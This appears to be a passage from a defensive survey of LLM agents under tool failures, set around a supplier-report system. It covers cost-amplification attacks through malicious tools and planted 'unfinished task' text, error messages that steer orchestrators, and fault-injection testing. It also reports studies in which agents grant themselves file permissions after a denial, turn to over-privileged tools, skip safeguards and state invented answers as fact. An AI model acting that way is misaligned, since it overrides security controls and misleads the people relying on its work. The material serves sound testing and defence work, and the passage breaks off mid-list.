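Staff also have to spend time finding out what went wrong. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns of alert fatigue among people who review the long logs that such agents produce. Staff time can easily cost more than the model. An employee who costs $60 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on each failed supplier report adds $15 per run, nearly as much as the thirty wasted assignments. A loop that stops after ten cycles and asks for help costs 44 cents in input tokens and the same $15 in staff time. An attacker who can trigger many such requests for help may therefore not need long loops.

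### What researchers have measured

The experiments differ most in what keeps the agent working. Plain errors are closest to the failing database. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against wasteful loops, but also ran an agent without it on 127 tasks, nearly all of them simulated customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The researchers intercepted up to four tool calls per task and returned a false timeout for each. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, this agent's average use rose 22 percent, from 179,400 to 218,300 tokens, while the share of tasks it completed correctly fell from 76 to 43 percent.

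An attacker can also persuade an agent that it hasn't finished. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed text suggesting this in material that agents read while answering research questions. The tools still worked, but the agents kept checking and searching. In one example, GPT-4o normally needed about six steps to work out which two Southeast Asian capitals are furthest apart. Under attack it took 24 steps, many of them searching websites for a table of distances, and gave the same answer.

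Other attacks make the work itself longer. Dong and Lu's skill, Clawdrain, made the agent pass several verification stages to get an ordinary result, and sent it back whenever its input was rejected. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method with a malicious tool server, automatically refined to maximize output while still letting the agent complete its task. Lee and colleagues registered 14 malicious tools alongside the normal ones. Some made the agent repeat steps, some sent it back to an earlier stage, and others gave it unrelated work.

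| Study | What prolonged the run | System and baseline | Unit | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to four false timeouts per task | 127 tasks, one model; same tasks without errors | Input and output tokens | 1.22 |
| Xu and colleagues | Text suggesting that the task was unfinished | 60 tasks, eight models, simulated tools; same tasks without the text | Steps and tokens | 3.57 for steps and 3.93 for tokens on average; peak of 25 for steps |
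| Dong and Lu | Staged verification with demands for repair | OpenClaw, three models; comparable normal requests | Input tokens | 2.74 to 16.40 |
| Lee and colleagues | Tools that sent the agent in circles or added work | Coding agent, seven problems, five models; same problems without these tools | Input and output tokens | 5.5 to 142.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool that withheld its result until the agent had made several long calls | Simulator, six models, 464 queries with one tool each; same queries with the honest tool | Output tokens | 65.5 to 658 |

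The figures for Clawdrain come from its November 2026 revision. Dong and Lu compared median token use under attack with that of ordinary requests, so their ratios show how far token use rises above a user's usual level, not how many tokens an attack adds to a particular task.

### Why the factors range from 1.2 to 658

Part of the range comes from differences in the baselines. The factor of 658 is for Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 output tokens per query and wrote 57,255 under attack. Chen and colleagues' agent already used 179,400 tokens on a normal task. The false timeouts added 38,900 tokens per task and the malicious tool added about 57,200 per query, which is only about 50% more, even though the factors differ more than five hundredfold. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the gap in money is wider, but still far less than five hundredfold.

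The same effect appears within a single study. In Lee and colleagues' coding agent, MiniMax-M2 had the highest amplification factor, 142, and used 6.5 million tokens per problem. GLM-4.6 had a factor of 101 but used 33.8 million tokens per problem, because its normal use was about seven times as high. A budget has to cover the absolute amount, so reports of an amplification factor should include the baseline.

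The estimate also depends on which tokens are counted. Zhou and colleagues describe their result as up to 658 times the cost per query, but they counted only output tokens and treated the growth in input as secondary. In Clawdrain, by contrast, Gemini processed 218,697 input tokens and generated only 1,273 output tokens in the most demanding setting, so rereading the history accounted for about 95 percent of the request's $0.29 cost at list prices. The same request cost about two cents without the attack.

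The rest of the range comes from differences in how the attacks work. Chen and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested three attacks on the same agent, tasks and model. At the highest intensity of each attack, false timeouts multiplied token use by 1.2, misleading text that stayed in the history by 1.5, and oversized tool results by 5.1. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, false timeouts raised token use from 139,300 to around 180,000, a factor of about 1.3.

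Plain errors add little because agents don't usually keep repeating a failed call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested one fault at a time and found that agents repeated exactly the same call after a fault in less than 2 percent of trials. A timeout added about half a step on average. A missing tool added 1.5 steps and a renamed parameter 1.9, because the agent had to rebuild its plan. If each of four timeouts adds half a step, a ten-cycle run grows to twelve cycles, and the formula gives 195,000 input tokens instead of 147,500, an increase of 32 percent. That is fairly close to the 22 percent that Chen and colleagues measured in a different system.

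A worst case would exceed these averages. Chen and colleagues stopped after four errors, but a hostile provider can make every call fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 25 to 32 percent of trials with a fault ended only because they reached the step limit, compared with 23 percent of trials without a fault. The average would probably be higher without that limit. A small number of runs may also account for most of the waste. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined computing errors inside the model, not tool failures, and found that bursts of runaway output accounted for 96 percent of the additional output tokens. The accounting agent's loop would barely show in an average over thousands of ordinary failures. Operators should therefore look at the most expensive runs as well as the mean.

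A tool that falsely reports progress can keep an agent running longer than one that returns errors. An error suggests that the route is blocked, but a message that one more stage remains gives the agent a reason to continue after every cycle, because the result seems close. Instructing the model to think more briefly doesn't solve this problem. Lee and colleagues tried a method that suppresses hesitant reasoning, and the model GLM-4.7 still used 13 times its normal number of tokens on programming problems. Shorter steps reduce d in the formula, but the attack mainly increases n.

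The cost also depends on the agent's task. Xu and colleagues found that agents resisted better on mathematical problems, where they could check their answers, than on open-ended questions with no clear point of completion. A supplier report is open-ended, since there is always another article to read. The researchers' fixed texts made runs 2.33 times as long on average. The higher figure of 3.57 came from a program that adapted the text to each model over up to twenty rounds per task, which an outsider with one chance to place a document could not easily do.

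Several of these experiments combine mechanisms, which limits what an operator can learn from them. Clawdrain mixes long inputs, multiple stages and demands for repair, and Dong and Lu measured only their joint effect. Even Chen and colleagues' false timeouts combined an error with a request to retry. Operators need separate estimates for database outages and malicious extensions. Clawdrain's factor of 16 would probably overestimate the resources wasted in an outage, and the factor of 1.2 would underestimate those wasted by a malicious extension.

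### Expensive runs that also fail

An attack can waste money without spoiling the result. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Llama-3.3-70B completed 96 percent of one set of queries correctly while following the malicious tool's procedure, compared with 98 percent normally. A company that checks only the final answers would not notice the attack until it received the bill.

Other runs cost more and still fail. In Clawdrain's most demanding setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 310,394 input tokens and didn't return the expected result. The request cost about $1.01 instead of $0.19. Lee and colleagues had to terminate several coding-agent runs that had used up their computing budget without producing any output, including one that used 971 times the normal number of tokens. With most models, their general-purpose agent kept nearly its normal accuracy on a set of difficult science questions while using 2.5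 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On the programming test HumanEval, however, three models solved fewer than a tenth of the problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that tasks with many intermediate checks give malicious tools more opportunities to interfere, and that some agents spoil a correct solution during the forced revisions.

The number of tokens used per completed task reflects both kinds of damage. Chen and colleagues' undefended agent used 179,400 tokens per attempt and succeeded in 76 percent of attempts, or about 236,000 tokens per success. With four timeouts, it used 218,300 tokens per attempt and succeeded in 43 percent, or about 508,000 per success. Tokens per attempt rose by only 22 percent, but tokens per success more than doubled. The second measure is more useful to an operator who has to repeat failed tasks or hand them to staff.

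Even this measure works only if somebody notices the failures. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the tools of four agents and found that 6 to 26 percent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Such a run may be short and use few tokens. If the supplier report contains invented delivery figures and the manufacturer renews the contract because of them, the resulting loss is unrelated to the model bill.

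### Systems with several agents

All five studies in the table tested single agents, and Xu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. None of them measured what happens when a failing tool makes a sub-agent give up and the orchestrator assigns the task again. The estimate of 32 times the normal cost for the supplier report is therefore calculated from assumed settings and has not been tested experimentally.

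Existing measurements of multi-agent systems concern related problems. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports token use up to 115.8 times the normal level, but the attack targeted the safety filter that checks messages between agents, not replanning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, chat and files could fall into conversational loops that consumed resources. Some also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, which can keep costing money after the conversation ends. The paper also cites earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

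*Agent Mesh* (2026) used methods closer to what an operator can do without waiting for such experiments. It studied the failures of one working system with a parent agent and sub-agents, took the costs from the platform's own records, and confirmed the causes by undoing the fixes to see whether the failures returned. Those failures were not attacks, but the operator of the supplier-report system could use the same kind of records to get real values for b, d and the normal number of cycles. The records can't show how often the orchestrator would reassign a subtask that keeps failing, because that may never have happened in ordinary use, so the operator has to make the database fail on purpose and count the reassignments.

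## Testing the system with controlled failures

Making the database fail on purpose shows how often the orchestrator reassigns a failing subtask, whether the limits found in the audit stop a run, and what the agents write when the delivery figures are missing. Because the test may start a replanning loop, it should run in a sandbox, a copy of the system that can't reach real records, suppliers or mailboxes. The copy needs the same code, models, prompts and limits as the live system, but its own account with the model provider and a spending cap that the provider enforces.

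### Four kinds of failure

Failures differ in whether they produce a visible error and whether a retry can clear them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these two distinctions into four kinds of failure. The examples here come from the supplier report.

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | The database refuses a query because of its rate limit, and accepts the same query a minute later | Wait, then retry once or twice |
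| Explicit, permanent | An administrator has deleted the deliveries table, so every query returns "not found" | Don't retry; use an approved alternative or report that the figures are missing |
| Implicit, transient | During a restart, the database returns a table with no rows; the next query returns all the deliveries | Notice that an established supplier must have delivered something, and query again |
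| Implicit, permanent | A faulty connector swaps two columns, so every response lists more defective valves than delivered ones | Stop using the tool; get the figures elsewhere or leave them out and explain why |

The error code of an explicit failure suggests how the agent should respond. ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built around this division, uses codes such as 503 (service unavailable) for transient failures and 410 (gone) for permanent ones. A hostile database provider can ignore that convention and answer every query with a request to try again later, so the operator should also test a permanent failure that carries a transient code. An agent that retries once or twice and then looks for another route handles both cases. Kaynar and colleagues gave the supervising agent in their study the same rule. In their sandbox, each retry had an even chance of clearing a transient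 failure, so two retries would clear three-quarters of them.

Implicit failures take more preparation, because the agent needs some way to discover the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes such a failure only if the agent could obtain contradicting evidence, with its normal tools and permissions, before it first uses the wrong information. An empty delivery table meets this condition if the database agent can also query the invoices, which show that the manufacturer paid for deliveries. If nothing the agent can reach contradicts the table, the test reveals a missing source of information and does little to measure how careful the agent is.

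Agents often don't look for evidence that a tool has failed. In one SSCBench failure, a tool reports that it has changed an airline reservation when it hasn't, and reading the reservation back would expose the error. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in only 17 of those runs, saw it too late in 27, and never saw it in 57. A tester who counts only the 101 can't tell whether agents ignored the evidence or hadn't seen it. Agents that ignored it might need a different model, while a program that reads every record back after a change would help those that hadn't seen it.

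### The test procedure

1. Choose the kind of failure, its place and its persistence. The place can be a tool call, a model call or a delegation to a sub-agent. The failure can last for one call, for several, or for the rest of the run.
2. Install an interceptor at that place. This is a small program that passes calls through until the chosen one arrives, then returns a prepared response.
3. Fix the prepared responses, so that every run meets the same ones.
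4. Run the task several times with the interceptor installed but no failure.
5. Run it at least as often with the failure, and check the interceptor's log to confirm that the failure occurred.
6. Compare the two sets of runs for success, recovery, repeated calls, tokens and side effects.

An interceptor can inject failures without changing the agents' code. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts interceptors between agents and their tools, models, safety checks and fellow agents. The injected failures include a delegation that times out, a reply that arrives 15 seconds late and a task that goes to the wrong agent. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a similar program that keeps matching records of normal and disturbed runs, though users have to compare them by hand.

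Fixing the tools' responses in advance is harder when the agent can choose among tools, since it may avoid the broken one. ToolMaze attaches the failure to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent tries first. Kaynar and colleagues specify a tool and part of the arguments, so a tester could, for example, disrupt only the queries about defects. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws its failures at random but uses the same random seeds for every version of the system it compares.

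Planned failures often don't happen. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a missing tool affected only 71 percent of the trials meant to include it, because some agents never called that tool. Kaynar and colleagues found that 84 of 307 truncated responses were identical to the originals, for instance because the original had only one row. Counting such runs as successful recoveries would make the system look more robust than it is. They can't replace failure-free runs either, because the agent may not have called any tools. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), 55 runs had no failure, and the agent made no tool call in 29 of them.

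The baseline needs several runs because agents vary so much. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two failure-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, with individual models ranging from 41.7 to 84.4 percent. After a timeout, agents reached the state of a failure-free run in 59.6 percent of trials. That is within the normal variation between runs, so comparing it with a perfect score would overstate the damage.

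*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* ran each task 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with them. Detecting rare loops requires more runs. If an operator sees no loop in 20 runs, the true rate could still be 14 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 20 runs would loop (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What to record

| Measure | What to count |
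|---|---|
| Task success rate | Runs with a correct result, as a share of all runs |
| Recovery rate | Runs in which the agent responded to the failure in a valid way, as a share of the runs that met it |
| Recovery cost | Extra steps after the failure, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Repeated calls | Calls to the failing tool, and reassignments of the same subtask |
| Tokens | Input, cached and output tokens for each agent |
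| Side effects | Emails, files, changed records and changed permissions |

The sandbox makes success easy to grade because the tester knows the true delivery figures. Grading behaviour is less reliable. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort runs into categories such as "retry loop" or "drift", the models agreed on 67 percent of the runs. They agreed on 94 percent when they only had to compare the final answer with the truth.

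ToolMaze counts three responses as recovery: retrying after a transient failure, taking another route, and stopping when no route exists. An agent can recover in this sense and still fail the task later. To compute the recovery cost, Zhu and colleagues count tool calls from the first failed response to the end of the task. For a successful run,

recovery cost = 1 − (steps needed ÷ steps taken),

and for a failed run the cost is 1. If the shortest way to finish the report after the failure takes 4 steps and the agents take 10, the cost is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

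The average cost over many runs is easy to misread. It is 0.6 for a system that always succeeds but takes 10 steps instead of 4, and also for one that recovers perfectly in 40 percent of runs and gives up at once in the rest. The first system wastes money on every run, while the second wastes little but delivers few reports. Operators worried about loops should therefore record the length and token use of failed runs separately.

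Side effects can turn an apparent recovery into a new problem. If the mail tool sends the writing agent's finished report but returns a timeout, a retry sends the report again. A test for this has to let the action happen and replace only the reply. Kaynar and colleagues observed a more worrying kind of recovery when they made files unreadable. DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7 percent of these tasks correctly under their normal setup, which blocked agents from changing file permissions, and 81.9 percent without the block. On a live system, an agent that raises its success rate by granting itself access after a denied request has overridden a security control.

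### How well agents recover in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services for travel, finance, shopping, office work and smart homes, and combined them into 400 tasks. Each task has a failure-free version and one version for each kind of failure, for a total of 2,000 instances. A hundred tasks have a single route to the goal. The others offer a substitute for one tool, for a chain of tools, or at several points. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the tasks, with at most 25 steps each.

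The models worked with two prompts. The standard prompt told them to complete every part of the task. The failure-aware prompt added that tools might fail or return strange data, listed what to check, and told them to stop and explain if no tool could complete a required step. The table gives the nine models' average recovery rate with the failure-aware prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success rate with each prompt. Without failures, that model succeeded in 77 percent of tasks.

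| Kind of failure | Recovery rate, nine models, failure-aware prompt | Task success, Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | Task success, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 81.44% | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| Explicit, permanent | 38.12% | 27.00% | 39.50% |
| Implicit, transient | 27.69% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Implicit, permanent | 17.58% | 6.00% | 25.25% |

Agents that respond to an error message by retrying do well when a retry is the right answer, but their recovery rate halves when they have to find another route or accept that there is none. Implicit failures are harder still, even when a simple retry would have returned correct data. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports the same weakness. Five agent configurations passed between 86 and 100 percent of tests in which a tool failed outright, depending on the failure, but only 42 to 52 percent of tests with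 bad data.

The failure-aware prompt helped every model, but some of the gain may not come from noticing failures. When a task has only one route and a tool on it fails permanently, ToolMaze counts an orderly stop as success. The standard prompt discourages stopping because it requires the agent to finish everything. An operator can check for the same conflict by reading the orchestrator's standing instructions. If they always require a complete report, the orchestrator has no acceptable way to end the run after a permanent failure.

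Having a substitute for one tool made recovery easier than having none, but the models' average performance fell as the number of possible routes grew. This suggests that a small set of approved fallbacks may be better than a large one, although the tasks with more routes were also longer.

With implicit permanent failures, the average recovery cost exceeded 0.7, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of many unnecessary tool calls. But most of these runs failed, and a failed run is scored 1 whether the agent made twenty useless calls or none, so the high average could equally come from long loops or from agents giving up early.

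Recovery from failures improved more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did. Among the six open-weight models, whose sizes are public, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.88 points in recovery, a 3.66-fold difference. The models come from several developers and also differ in training and design, so the exact ratio could easily change if a few more were included. The difference still gives operators a reason to repeat their failure tests after switching to a better model, rather than assume that it also recovers better.

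Failures in ToolMaze are easier to recover from than those an attacker would cause. ToolMaze disturbs at most one tool in each group of equivalents, so a failed tool always has a working substitute. An attacker might be able to block both a database and its backup copy. Zhu and colleagues say they have not yet modeled malicious failures.

### Noticing, replanning, recovering and repeating

A low recovery rate can mean that agents missed the failures, or that they noticed them but found no way around them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* separates these cases in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 tasks. To measure detection, a language model that didn't know which trials contained a failure judged whether the agent had treated the tool's response as a problem. The measures of replanning, recovery and repetition came from the logs. Replanning meant that the next action used a different tool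 or different arguments, a looser definition than changing the remaining steps of a plan. Recovery meant reaching the same final state as a failure-free run, and repetition meant calling the same tool at least three times in a row.

Agents noticed 91.3 percent of explicit failures and 58.8 percent of implicit ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of cases where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8 percent overstates how well they detect implicit failures. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the recovery rate, from a baseline of 63.3 percent to 39.9 percent. Corrupted values seemed harmless only because the recovery measure compares the final state of files and accounts, which does not change when an agent copies a wrong delivery figure into its report.

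A model that scores higher on one of the four measures can score lower on another. Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they act, and each had a sibling that doesn't. Compared with their siblings, the reasoning models noticed failures less often (by 9.3 percentage points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and recovered about equally often. A tester who measured only replanning would have judged the reasoning models more adaptable.

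Repetition is the measure closest to a loop. Agents repeated tool calls in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of trials, depending on the kind of failure, but nearly always changed the arguments. A test that counts only identical calls would miss most of this repetition. The trials stopped after 15 tool calls, so they don't measure how long an agent would have continued.

Adding a line to one model family's prompt with an instruction to check each result briefly made no measurable difference to how often the agents noticed failures. The longer prompt in ToolMaze did help, possibly because it listed specific things to check and included instructions for what to do next. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

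### Failures in the coordination between agents

In a system with several agents, a tester also has to disturb what the agents send each other. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 types of failure. It alters prompts, rewrites an agent's output before the next agent reads it, and redirects or duplicates messages. The paper applies these failures to three multi-agent programs. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and sends faulty answers back for revision. Camel has two agents work together, in these tests to shop in a simulated web store.

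Jia and colleagues first found the tasks that each program could solve undisturbed, then measured how many of those it still solved when they introduced failures. When they corrupted the plan, for example by making two steps depend on each other, MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 still solved 44 percent. Table-Critic solved more than 89 percent, because its critic caught the errors and started another round. An attacker can try to prolong this kind of feedback loop. The study measured success but not token use, so an operator who adds a critic because of this result should test how many tokens the system uses when the critic rejects every answer.

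Three of the failure types affect messages directly. They send a message back to its sender so that the agents go in circles, duplicate it many times, or deliver it to agents that don't need it. MetaGPT still solved over 93 percent of its tasks because fixed rules in its code filter out such messages. This result comes from only one program, because the other two have no component in which to inject these failures. The rules also depend on the messages being recognisably the same. If an orchestrator reassigns the delivery subtask in new words each time, such a filter might let the messages through.

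Jia and colleagues also distinguish between fixing an immediate error and completing the task. When they gave agents the wrong tool or faulty arguments, the programs responded in at least 85 percent of cases, and every response fixed the immediate error. But in some combinations of program and failure, little more than 61 percent of these tasks succeeded. A repaired call in the log is therefore not evidence that the report is right.

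Where a failure occurs can matter more than what type it is. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed messages at three points: when an agent requested an action, when a result came back, and when one agent handed its findings to the next. On a group of administrative tasks, hierarchical systems, which have an agent in charge like the supplier-report system, succeeded in roughly 35 to 76 percent of runs after losing a result but in none after losing a handoff. Flat systems succeeded in at least 94 percent of runs after losing a handoff. They did better mainly when the next agent could still get the evidence another way.

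In matched comparisons, switching to the flat structure also rescued more failed runs (19 to 27 percent) than switching models (at most 4.5 percent). For the supplier report, the tester should start with the handoff in which the database agent returns its figures, dropping the message in one set of runs and removing half its content in another. Partial messages are worth testing separately because, in *When Messages Go Wrong*, 76 percent of the failures they caused gave no immediate signal, compared with 21 percent of failures overall.

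### Why passing random tests is not enough

Many tests inject failures at random. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for instance, makes tool calls fail with a set probability, 20 percent in its main experiment. This is a sensible way to imitate an unreliable network, but it provides little evidence about attacks, because an attacker can choose which calls fail.

In the supplier-report system, the database agent has ten turns per assignment. If each turn contains one query and each query fails independently with a probability of 20 percent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The operator could run random tests for years without seeing the orchestrator reassign the subtask after a complete failure. But the company that hosts the database can make all ten queries fail in any run it chooses.

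An experiment in another field compares random errors with deliberately harmful ones. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studies a program in which a language model guides the search for good machine-learning settings, and replaces some of the program's choices. Random replacements hardly mattered, even in every round, because the program kept its best result so far and random choices still explored new settings. Deliberately bad replacements caused real damage once they exceeded a threshold, which was 60 to 90 percent of rounds on the main datasets. Tool-using agents work differently, so these thresholds don't carry over, but the experiment shows that the danger depends on which failures occur as well as how often.

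Timing also matters. Most models in *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) performed worst when disturbances came mid-task, possibly because agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left at the end. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, half the failures came by the third step, so its results may understate the damage a well-timed failure can do.

Since no test can cover every possible attacker, the operator first has to write down an attacker allowance that states which components the attacker controls, how many calls they can disturb, what responses they can return, and whether they can watch the run and adapt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends measuring recovery from ordinary failures over a declared list of failures and operating conditions. The allowance should be based on the audit. For example, someone who exhausts a shared rate limit can cause refusals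 but can't invent delivery figures, whereas the hosting company can do both.

If the attacker can disturb only a few queries, testers can try every combination. Suppose the attacker can disturb at most two of the database agent's first four queries, each in one of four ways. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to disturb one query and 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 ways to disturb two, for a total of 112. A normal supplier report costs about 53 cents in input tokens, so running each variant five times would cost about $300. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because disturbed runs take longer.

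With a larger allowance, the tester has to search selectively. A total outage is the obvious first test because it takes only a few runs, but it may not be the worst case, since an agent may soon give up on a database that never responds and keep working with one that responds occasionally. The tester can fuzz failure schedules as AgentDoS fuzzes requests, by repeatedly altering the ones that did the most harm. *FLARE* (2026) applies a related method to multi-agent systems, coverage-guided fuzzing, which favours tests that make a program do something it hasn't done before.

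The tester should search separately for the run that uses the most tokens and the run that produces the most misleading answer. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times ended 7 percent of runs with a false answer stated as fact, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that retried at most once. A search that scores runs only by token use would therefore tend to miss the short runs in which the orchestrator quietly accepts the supplier's own figures.

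It helps to set the pass conditions before the search begins. For the supplier report, they might be that every run within the allowance ends below a stated cost, that no agent changes a permission or sends anything twice, and that the report includes a notice when the delivery figures are missing or come from a substitute source. The system fails if any run violates a condition, even if the average result is good.

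Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on the damage, because an untested schedule may be worse. An upper bound has to come from the limits in the code, and the tests can check whether those limits hold. For example, with the nested retries from the cost estimate, a total outage should produce at most 36 queries. If the database's log shows more, the limits don't cover some feedback path.

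## Keeping failures from redirecting the agents

A limit of 36 queries keeps a database outage from draining the budget, but after the last query fails, the orchestrator still has to choose between getting the delivery figures some other way and finishing the report without them. An attacker who wants to influence the report cares more about that choice than about the wasted queries.

A failure can remove the option that the planner would have preferred. The planner then takes a fallback, which in the supplier report could be less accurate (last month's export), less trusted (the supplier's own published figures) or more powerful (a maintenance account that can also change orders). A failure also produces an error message, which the planner may treat as guidance. If the database connector returns an error that recommends a substitute source, the orchestrator's model receives the recommendation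 alongside the user's request and may follow it. Someone who exhausts a shared rate limit can only remove an option, while the company that hosts the database or the author of the connector can also put guidance in the error message.

### What agents do when the preferred tool fails

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether failures push agents towards more powerful tools. They wrote 544 simulated tasks with six tools each, any one of which could do the job. Three tools had narrow permissions, and the other three had more than the task required, such as administrator rights or a way around an approval step. The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions.

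Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying every narrow one in more than 30 percent of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in only 53 tasks (just under 10 percent): 5 times immediately, 13 times after trying one narrow tool, and 35 times after trying two. A model that looks careful in ordinary use may therefore switch to broader tools when someone makes its narrow ones fail.

Instructing the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once those tools had failed. Training them to do so worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's use of broad tools from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, but that is still too high for a reliable security boundary. General safety training made Qwen2.5-7B refuse far more harmful requests, yet the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

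Sometimes the failing tool is a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) disrupted services that back up a file before a change, scan a document before an upload, or check access before a database query. An attacker could do this by using up a quota that the scanning service shares with another application. When the researchers targeted these services, agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. With randomly placed failures, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs, partly because random failures hit the safeguards less often. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still delivered what the user asked for, so a test of task success would not have revealed the problem.

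Agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 undisturbed runs, so failures weren't the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini never applied it in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. Clearer error messages made little difference in a follow-up experiment, where agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs with an explicit failure and 48 of 142 runs with an unknown status. In 68 runs they proceeded even though a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing.

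### When the error report steers the planner

Besides results, agents in a team exchange status reports, error messages and progress updates, which the orchestrator uses to decide which agent works next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that hostile content in a file or web page can enter these messages and lead an orchestrator to call agents that the task doesn't need, including agents that run code. The sub-agents in these experiments were not malicious, but they included the attacker's text in their own reports, and the orchestrator trusted it because it came from its own team. Computer scientists call such an intermediary a confused deputy, meaning a component that is tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf.

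The attack worked on three open-source frameworks where older kinds of injected instruction almost never did. In some runs it succeeded even after an individual agent had refused to take part. The models date from 2024, so the success rates are poor evidence about current systems. The design flaw is less dated, because an orchestrator that receives free text still can't reliably tell a sub-agent's own findings from text the sub-agent read.

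Even harmless advice in an error message can change what recent models do. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used tool servers and found that 949 included a recommended next step. They also tested five OpenAI models on tasks where a login had expired and the agent could log in again. When the message gave only the cause, the agents recovered in 82 percent of trials. When it also included advice to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, they recovered in 45 percent. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75 to 6 percent, usually because it stopped and left the repair to the user.

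Deleting the advice before the agent read it brought recovery from expired logins back to 82 percent, and a small model could do this. But after a rate limit or a missing permission, agents told only the cause of the failure gave up in at least 89 percent of trials, because they needed to be told what to try. The filter has been tested only on harmless messages, and a hostile provider could write one to get past it.

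Developers can write the recovery advice themselves instead of letting the tool supply it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a 2026 coding agent that adds recovery guidance from developer-written templates and allows three attempts on the same error. This would work as a defence only if the tool's original text were also kept out of the planner's prompt.

### Fixing the permitted routes in advance

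A stricter defence limits which steps the planner can take, whatever it has read. In conventional software, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths a policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts this definition to agents by requiring the plan to come from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Data from tools may select among the plan's existing branches but may not add new ones. The plan for the supplier report could include a branch that reads the backup copy if the database fails. An error could then trigger that branch, but no error message could add an agent that runs code.

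ControlValve, which Jha, Triedman, Wagle and Shmatikov presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies this idea to teams of agents. It addresses attackers who influence the orchestrator through what agents report, without compromising the orchestrator itself. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe how it works and compare it with a system of their own:

1. Before the run, ControlValve derives a grammar from the task, which specifies the agents that may run and the order in which they may follow one another.
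2. A language model adds rules for the instructions to each agent. The rules cover valid inputs, the origin of the data, and whether a step suits the task.
3. During the run, the orchestrator may call an agent only if the call satisfies both the grammar and the rules.
4. If a call fails the check, ControlValve selects another agent that the grammar permits.

Mallick and colleagues object that this leaves no good way to handle surprises. A policy written in advance has to allow for every agent that might fail and every agent that might then be needed, so it hardly restricts anything. A new policy written after each surprise would depend on what the agents have reported so far, so a hostile report could influence the policy meant to contain it.

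How serious this is depends on the task. It is hard to list the ways a new kind of request can go wrong, but a manufacturer that produces the same kind of supplier report every week can probably list the three or four failures that matter and choose a fallback for each.

### Restricting what a failure report can contain

Kaer, a system Mallick and colleagues published in November 2026, lets the planner revise the plan during the run without seeing the agents' text. The researchers assume that any agent may be malicious and may return anything at any time, but they trust the orchestrator, its planner, the policies, the language models and the tool servers. They don't cover agents that misuse tools they are allowed to use, and they don't try to establish whether an agent's results are correct. The supplier report faces a wider threat, because the company that hosts the database may itself be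 hostile.

Applied to the supplier report, Kaer would work as follows:

1. **Plan.** The user lists the capabilities that the task may use. A registry records what each agent can do and which agents may receive its output. The planner writes a short plan within these limits.
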